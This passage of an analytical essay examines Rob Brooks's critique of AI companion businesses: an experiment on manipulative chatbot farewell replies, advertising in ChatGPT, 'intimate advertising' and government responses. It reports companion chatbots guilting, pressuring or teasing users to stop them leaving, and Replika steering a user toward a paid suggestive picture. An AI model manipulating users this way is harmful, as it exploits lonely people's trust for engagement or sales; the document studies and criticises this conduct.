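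The paper's abstract mentions four preregistered experiments, but the text describes three with human participants, each with over 1,100 American adults. In the first, people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for fifteen minutes and then said goodbye. They got either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last, a different group read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows these results beside the audit's.

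| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
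| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14 times in the messages users sent after saying goodbye. The multiple is large because hardly anyone who got a neutral reply wrote again. In absolute terms, the most effective reply gained about three messages and 80 seconds.

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and the other replies did so partly by making them angry. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". This politeness fits Brooks's view that people treat anything that talks with the manners they use with other people.

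The evidence fits Brooks's account of attachment less well. In the remaining experiment, the researchers tried the hint on people who had chatted for either five minutes or fifteen, and it worked equally well on both groups, so it evidently doesn't depend on a relationship. None of the experiments measured dependence, which develops over months. They support only the narrower conclusion that a chatbot can briefly keep people chatting after they have decided to leave.

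The ratings of intention to quit matter most for the subscription argument, because a subscription company loses money when people quit. Clingy and coercive replies raised that intention sharply, and also made people more inclined to warn others and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. Brooks's model gives users some protection here, since a company that depends on renewals should want to get rid of such replies. But the hint, which kept people longest, did not raise their intention to quit. A company could therefore drop the manipulation that paying customers notice and punish, and safely keep the kind they don't mind.

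It is not clear that anyone designed these replies. "I exist solely for you" kept people for less than a minute and put many of them off the app, yet it belongs to the second most common type in the audit. A company carefully optimising for renewals would probably have dropped it. Character.AI advertises characters that its users create, so some of the manipulation may come from the people who wrote the characters, or from patterns the models learned in training. The researchers leave the cause open. Whatever the cause, the companies profit from the replies that work and have little reason to look for them.

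### Better than nothing, for some people

Brooks's own experience did not resemble dependence. In the Quillette essay, he describes returning to Hope after several years, during something of a slump. She showed no resentment at his absence and remembered him as well as before. He concluded that being able to ignore a virtual friend for years was, on balance, a good thing. His experience contrasts with the audit, in which the most common manipulative reply was a complaint that the user was leaving too soon.

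Brooks liked talking to her, and thought the app showed about the right amount of apparent empathy. He writes that chatbots resemble social media and junk food in satisfying some appetites while giving "at least partial nourishment". He answers the objection that a conversation with software is too one-sided to be real by arguing that human conversations are seldom equal either. His examples are bosses with their employees and a singer in front of a stadium crowd. Being better than nothing is enough for some users, he adds, "particularly those users who have nothing better".

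Brooks is more critical of the sexual companions he tried, which seemed to him built to flatter "a certain kind of virginal male ego". He dismisses the messages they send during the day as "narcissistic supply". He also repeats his worry that virtual friends compete with human ones for people's limited time.

Brooks writes that he never yearned to chat with Hope or any other chatbot he tested. He missed being surprised, and guaranteed validation didn't thrill him. He wonders whether he just isn't lonely enough.

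That guess points to a difficulty for the subscription model that he doesn't pursue. People like Brooks, who have friends and find the chatbot a little dull, can easily drop it and will bring the company little money. Those with nobody else to talk to have more reason to keep renewing. If so, the people who benefit most from a companion are also the easiest for a company to exploit, by raising the price or removing something they have come to rely on.

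## The turn to advertising and the response of governments, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, Brooks's concern widened from single companion apps to conversational AI as a whole, and ChatGPT began to carry advertisements. Unlike subscriptions, advertising brings in money from users who can't or won't pay, including some of the lonely users who have nobody else to talk to. Brooks's reasons for widening his focus start in a paper about evolution.

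### Partners and parasites

In 2024 Brooks published "How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?" in The Quarterly Review of Biology. He asked how everyday use of AI could affect natural selection over many generations, leaving aside scenarios in which AI annihilates or enslaves humanity. In the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways*, he predicted smaller brains and selection on attention spans, personality types and susceptibility to mood disorders. He thought AI friends and intimates were probably already affecting who finds a mate. He admitted to "considerable speculation" and expected the genetic effects to be small compared with the immediate effects on people's lives.

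Brooks's comparison of AI systems to other species that live alongside humans matters to his commercial argument. In Worldcrunch's copy of his essay about the paper, he writes that the spread of AI into all sorts of applications looks to an evolutionary biologist like microbes, plants and animals proliferating in a landscape. Species can help each other or live off each other, so he asks which kind of relationship people have with AI.

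Brooks's example of a mutualism, in which each species provides something the other needs, is ordinary computing. In *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, the version of the essay published by Live Science, he calls computers "beasts of computational burden". He says human brains have shrunk over recent millennia because writing and shared knowledge took over some of the work of remembering, and he thinks AI may take over more. This doesn't alarm him, since smaller brains make birth safer for mother and baby. He thinks people could still do remarkable things "as long as they can access the AI", though that is a significant condition when a company controls the access.

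Brooks uses social media as his example of a parasite, which lives at its host's expense. Mutualists, species that benefit each other, can evolve into parasites, and he thinks the platforms did something similar. They began as a useful way to stay connected, then took up so much attention that many users no longer had enough time for sleep or for each other. He thinks AI could also become parasitic if it gets better at holding attention by stoking anger and encouraging people to compare themselves with others. The best outcome he sees in that case is that humans evolve a stronger resistance to it.

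Brooks doesn't put virtual friends in either category. He says that they might make people warier of anyone they meet through a screen, or that future humans might feel less lonely without company and become more solitary.

The comparison doesn't explain why a helpful platform would turn into a harmful one. In nature, a variant that takes more from its host can leave more offspring. The commercial equivalent would be a company that tries several versions of a product and keeps the one that keeps people using it longest. That pays much better if the company sells its users' attention than if it charges a flat fee. Brooks doesn't state this explicitly in the essay, but his argument depends on it, and it makes the arrival of advertising in chatbots more important than any single feature.

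### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 and was describing a test by the end of March. Kathryn Backholer and Raffaele Ciriello responded with a "public health warning" in *The Lancet*. In *Artificial Intimacy News #18*, Brooks quotes their view that the move was predictable, given the heavy losses from running AI models and the proven profits of targeted advertising. Brooks himself forecasts that chatbots will turn out to be "social media on steroids" and that their effects will be just as "devastating".

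OpenAI said in January that the advertisements would be labelled and appear below ChatGPT's answers. The current conversation would help determine which advertisement a user saw, but advertisers would not see the conversation or influence the answer. OpenAI also said it would not show advertisements to under-18s or alongside subjects such as mental health and politics. Backholer and Ciriello describe the safeguards as voluntary, which means OpenAI can drop them if it needs the money.

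OpenAI's advertising plan covers low-cost versions of ChatGPT as well as the free one. The distinction Brooks drew in 2023 between customers and products doesn't work for people who subscribe to a low-cost version, because they are both. They would have to pay for a more expensive version to avoid advertising.

The forecast of "social media on steroids" has some support, because the source of income is the same and people tell a chatbot things that a social media company would have to guess from their clicks. In the same issue, Brooks links to a report that people share more with AI sex therapists than with human ones. But a labelled hotel advertisement under a question about a holiday looks more like search advertising than like a social media feed. Whether the forecast is fair depends a lot on how advertisers pay. If they pay each time someone sees an advertisement, the chatbot company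 gains from longer conversations, as social media companies do. If they pay only when someone buys, it gains from being persuasive, and a short conversation may work just as well.

Advertising also weakens the distinction other critics have drawn between companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. Muldoon and Parke left general-purpose chatbots out of their 2025 analysis because the financial incentives behind them were "markedly different". They see an "engagement-wellbeing paradox" in companion apps. Users want relief from loneliness, but the more they depend on a companion, the more data and revenue they provide, so a company can profit by prolonging their loneliness. A company that earns advertising revenue from a general-purpose chatbot can have the same incentive, at least with people who use the chatbot as a friend.

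### How a companion could sell things

In Jacobin's *Intimate Advertising, the Next Frontier in AI Manipulation*, James Muldoon calls the next step "intimate advertising" and imagines an AI friend persuading its user to buy hiking boots. It has data on the user's hobbies, their recent stress and when their favourite brand has a sale, and it sends a link at the moment they are most likely to buy. Muldoon thinks the qualities that make companions comforting, such as seeming caring and impartial, would also make them very good at selling. Before OpenAI announced its plans, he predicted that no emotionally attuned AI used around the world would stay free of advertising, and so far he has been right about ChatGPT.

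Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, gives a real example of a companion being used to sell a product, in this case the companion itself. Claire Boine, a researcher, downloaded Replika and set it to friendship mode. Within three minutes and sixteen messages, it told her that it missed her and offered to send a selfie. She then saw a blurred, suggestive picture and an invitation to subscribe to see it clearly.

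Figueroa's other examples are hypothetical. A user who mentions stress gets a recommendation for a mindfulness app, and one who feels insecure hears about a beauty product in the same sympathetic tone. A "ghostbot", which imitates someone who has died, suggests products that recall the dead person. He says companion apps have not yet fully built such advertising into their business, and it is an open question whether they will.

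Muldoon's and Figueroa's accounts together give a sequence of five steps, some of which have already happened:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The user confides in the companion | Observed, for example in the chats that Character.AI users donated to researchers |
| The company uses conversations to choose advertisements | Meta announced this for its chatbots in October 2025; Luka says it doesn't do this with Replika |
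| The software picks the moment when the user is easiest to persuade | Forecast |
| The companion makes the offer in its own voice | Observed for Replika's own subscription; forecast for other companies' products |
| The user buys because they trust the companion | Forecast; the nearest test is the week-long WhatsApp experiment, in which people installed a harmless app |

The third and fifth steps would do the most damage but have the least evidence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which maps how companions might cause harm, has the same problem and describes its causal claims as speculative and untested.

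Muldoon and Figueroa disagree somewhat about where the danger lies. Muldoon mainly worries that companions could build complete psychological profiles of users and do what the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica "only pretended it could". Figueroa is more concerned with the setting. He thinks even an accurate recommendation does harm if it is disguised as care, because the user has no reason to be on guard. He adds that the company hardly needs a profile, since the user has just typed out what is troubling them.

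The political experiments described earlier fit Figueroa's version better. Knowing a few facts about people made chatbots barely more persuasive, which is some evidence against the profiling theory, though buying a product differs from changing one's mind about policy. Researchers could test his version quite easily by having a companion recommend the same product, with and without a label, to people who have used the companion for a month.

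Brooks also suggests that hidden selling might go unnoticed for a long time because each purchase is small and seems harmless. Few people would complain about any one purchase, and the losses would show only when someone added them up.

Brooks's essay "The sociopath in your pocket", of 26 June 2025, opens with a story about a woman called Bel, who falls in love slowly as a "steady trickle of conversation" with Cy wears down her reservations. Brooks's account of intimacy depends on this gradual process. An advertiser would need it too, because a pitch in the first few minutes, like the one Boine received, comes before any trust has formed.

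### Charging for training data

Two weeks earlier, Brooks had raised a different way to deal with the companies' use of data. In the title of an essay dated 10 June 2025, he asked whether it was time to charge for AI training data and build a global wealth fund. He described companies as "mining the history of human creativity and experience". According to the subtitle, societies can learn from fossil fuels and avoid the mistakes they made with social media, cigarettes and alcohol. In 2021 he had instead wanted governments to limit data monopolies and regulate for safety.

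*Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data*, an earlier proposal on Schneier on Security, describes how such a fund could work in the United States. Large technology companies would pay into it whenever their models produced output, and in return they would get a licence to train on public data. Hobbyists and small American businesses would pay nothing. All Americans would receive money from the fund, but the amount would not depend on how much they had written, because that would encourage people to produce a lot of worthless text.

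A fee on output would also bear on Brooks's concerns. Each reply would cost the company a little more, so it would have less incentive to keep users talking for hours. But companies might recover the cost by selling more advertising.

Such a fund also fails to address how companies use what people confess to their companions. It would compensate the public for the books, posts and pictures used to train a model, but a company could pay its full share and still use those confessions to sell things. Figueroa makes a related criticism of lawyers who treat every problem with companions as one of data protection. A company can satisfy the rules on notice and consent while its chatbot exploits a user's dependence. This criticism also applies to some of Brooks's argument, since he often describes the problem as one of who owns the data.

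The idea has made the most political progress for professional creators. In August 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) doubted that ordinary people whose posts had trained AI would get "a penny". In July 2026, Australia's prime minister said that writers, journalists and artists must retain ownership of their work and control its price. In reactions published by the University of Sydney (2026), one expert thought he had left open the possibility of a fund to compensate them for past use. That would be a national scheme for creators, much narrower than a global fund for everyone.

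### What the official responses reach

According to Muldoon, California's companion law requires companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI and to take measures against risks such as suicide and self-harm. He objects that these safety requirements do not address commercial incentives. A company could meet both and still have its chatbot recommend products such as hiking boots. Disclosure may also do little to weaken attachment, since the experiments on closeness found that people still warmed to a partner they believed was an AI.

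In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they profit from users' engagement with companion chatbots and how they use or share what users say. Brooks has been asking similar questions since 2021. The orders gather information but don't restrict anything.

Figueroa thinks the FTC could do more with its existing powers. The Supreme Court has curtailed the agency's ability to recover money from companies that deceive people, but the agency can still write rules against unfair or deceptive practices. He points to its 1997 case over Joe Camel, a cartoon character that advertised cigarettes. He thinks the campaign was wrong because it disguised selling as children's entertainment, and that a companion that disguises selling as sympathy does the same to lonely adults. European law may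 already cover this, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding a message's commercial purpose as misleading if it is likely to change what a consumer buys.

These rules would affect only the revenue that depends on concealment. They would not restrict clearly labelled advertisements or any design that keeps people talking.

The verdict against Meta and YouTube comes closer to addressing the problem of design. In 2026 the two companies lost a major trial over social media addiction and were found negligent, meaning they had failed to take reasonable care. Such a finding can make harmful products expensive for the companies that sell them, but it doesn't stop them from selling advertising or collecting data. The verdict also concerns social media, so its usefulness in cases about chatbots depends partly on whether courts accept the similarity Brooks sees between the two.

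The mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida brought a similar case against Character.AI after his suicide, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged him to harm himself. Figueroa reports that the parties reached a settlement in principle in January 2026, about fifteen months after the mother filed the case, so no court ruled on the merits.

Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that the company was nevertheless capping use by under-18s at two hours a day, banning open-ended chats for them and phasing out their access. Young users filled forums with panic and grief, and some wrote about losing "the only 'person' who listens". The company made these changes for safety, but it also gave up a group of highly engaged users, which a law about warnings would not have required, while adults' conversations remain as valuable to it as before.

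China has gone furthest, with interim measures on "anthropomorphic interaction services" that came into force on 15 July 2026. Brooks, in *Artificial Intimacy News #19*, says they restrict technologies that let users interact emotionally with humanlike AI. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had already switched off that capacity in their chatbots. Brooks takes Beijing's message to be that AI is approved for work, teaching and learning but not for emotional interaction, and he notes that there seemed to be a considerable backlash from users.

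This is the bluntest way to cut off revenue, because a company can't make money from attachment to a product it has withdrawn. Withdrawal doesn't by itself delete the conversations the company has already stored. It also takes companions away from people who had come to rely on them, as the Italian order did to Replika's users in 2023, but it affects a much larger group. Brooks has argued since 2021 for controlling the business and tolerating the technology, and China's approach, as he describes it, is nearly the reverse.

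### Who benefits, and what nobody knows yet

Banning companions would hurt any users who benefit from them, and Brooks continues to report that some do. In issue 18, a few paragraphs from his remark about steroids, he writes that it is "wonderful, if also daunting" to see Irfan Wahyuddi's research on the many benefits that Indonesian migrant workers in Hong Kong get from artificial intimacy. These workers face difficult working, financial and social conditions. Brooks's source is the announcement of a university seminar, which is not evidence of how large the benefits are or how long they last. But without a chatbot these workers may well have nobody, and Brooks has had people in that position in mind from the start.

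The usual reply is that users who take this comfort later lose the ability to get on with people. In issue 19, Brooks discusses an article in The Conversation in which Luke Brunning argues that skills of intimacy waste away when machines do the work. Brooks recognises this as a common theme in writing about technology and calls it "an open empirical question" that needs more well-designed research.

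Sherry Turkle, who studies how people use technology and has also written a book titled *Artificial Intimacy*, is much less willing to wait. According to The Common Reader's review of the book, she describes case after case in which the most harmful chatbots were those optimised for empathy and engagement. They were so heavily geared towards empathy that they failed to detect paranoia and disordered thinking. Her cases are good evidence that such harm happens, but they can't show how often it does or whether users in general become worse at friendship.

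Brooks is right that the question is open, but this makes his certainty about "devastating" consequences harder to justify. He could answer that he expects the damage to come from companies competing for attention, whatever companionship itself does to people's skills. Researchers could separate these effects by randomly assigning people a companion designed to maximise engagement or one that lets them leave easily, then comparing their friendships several months later.
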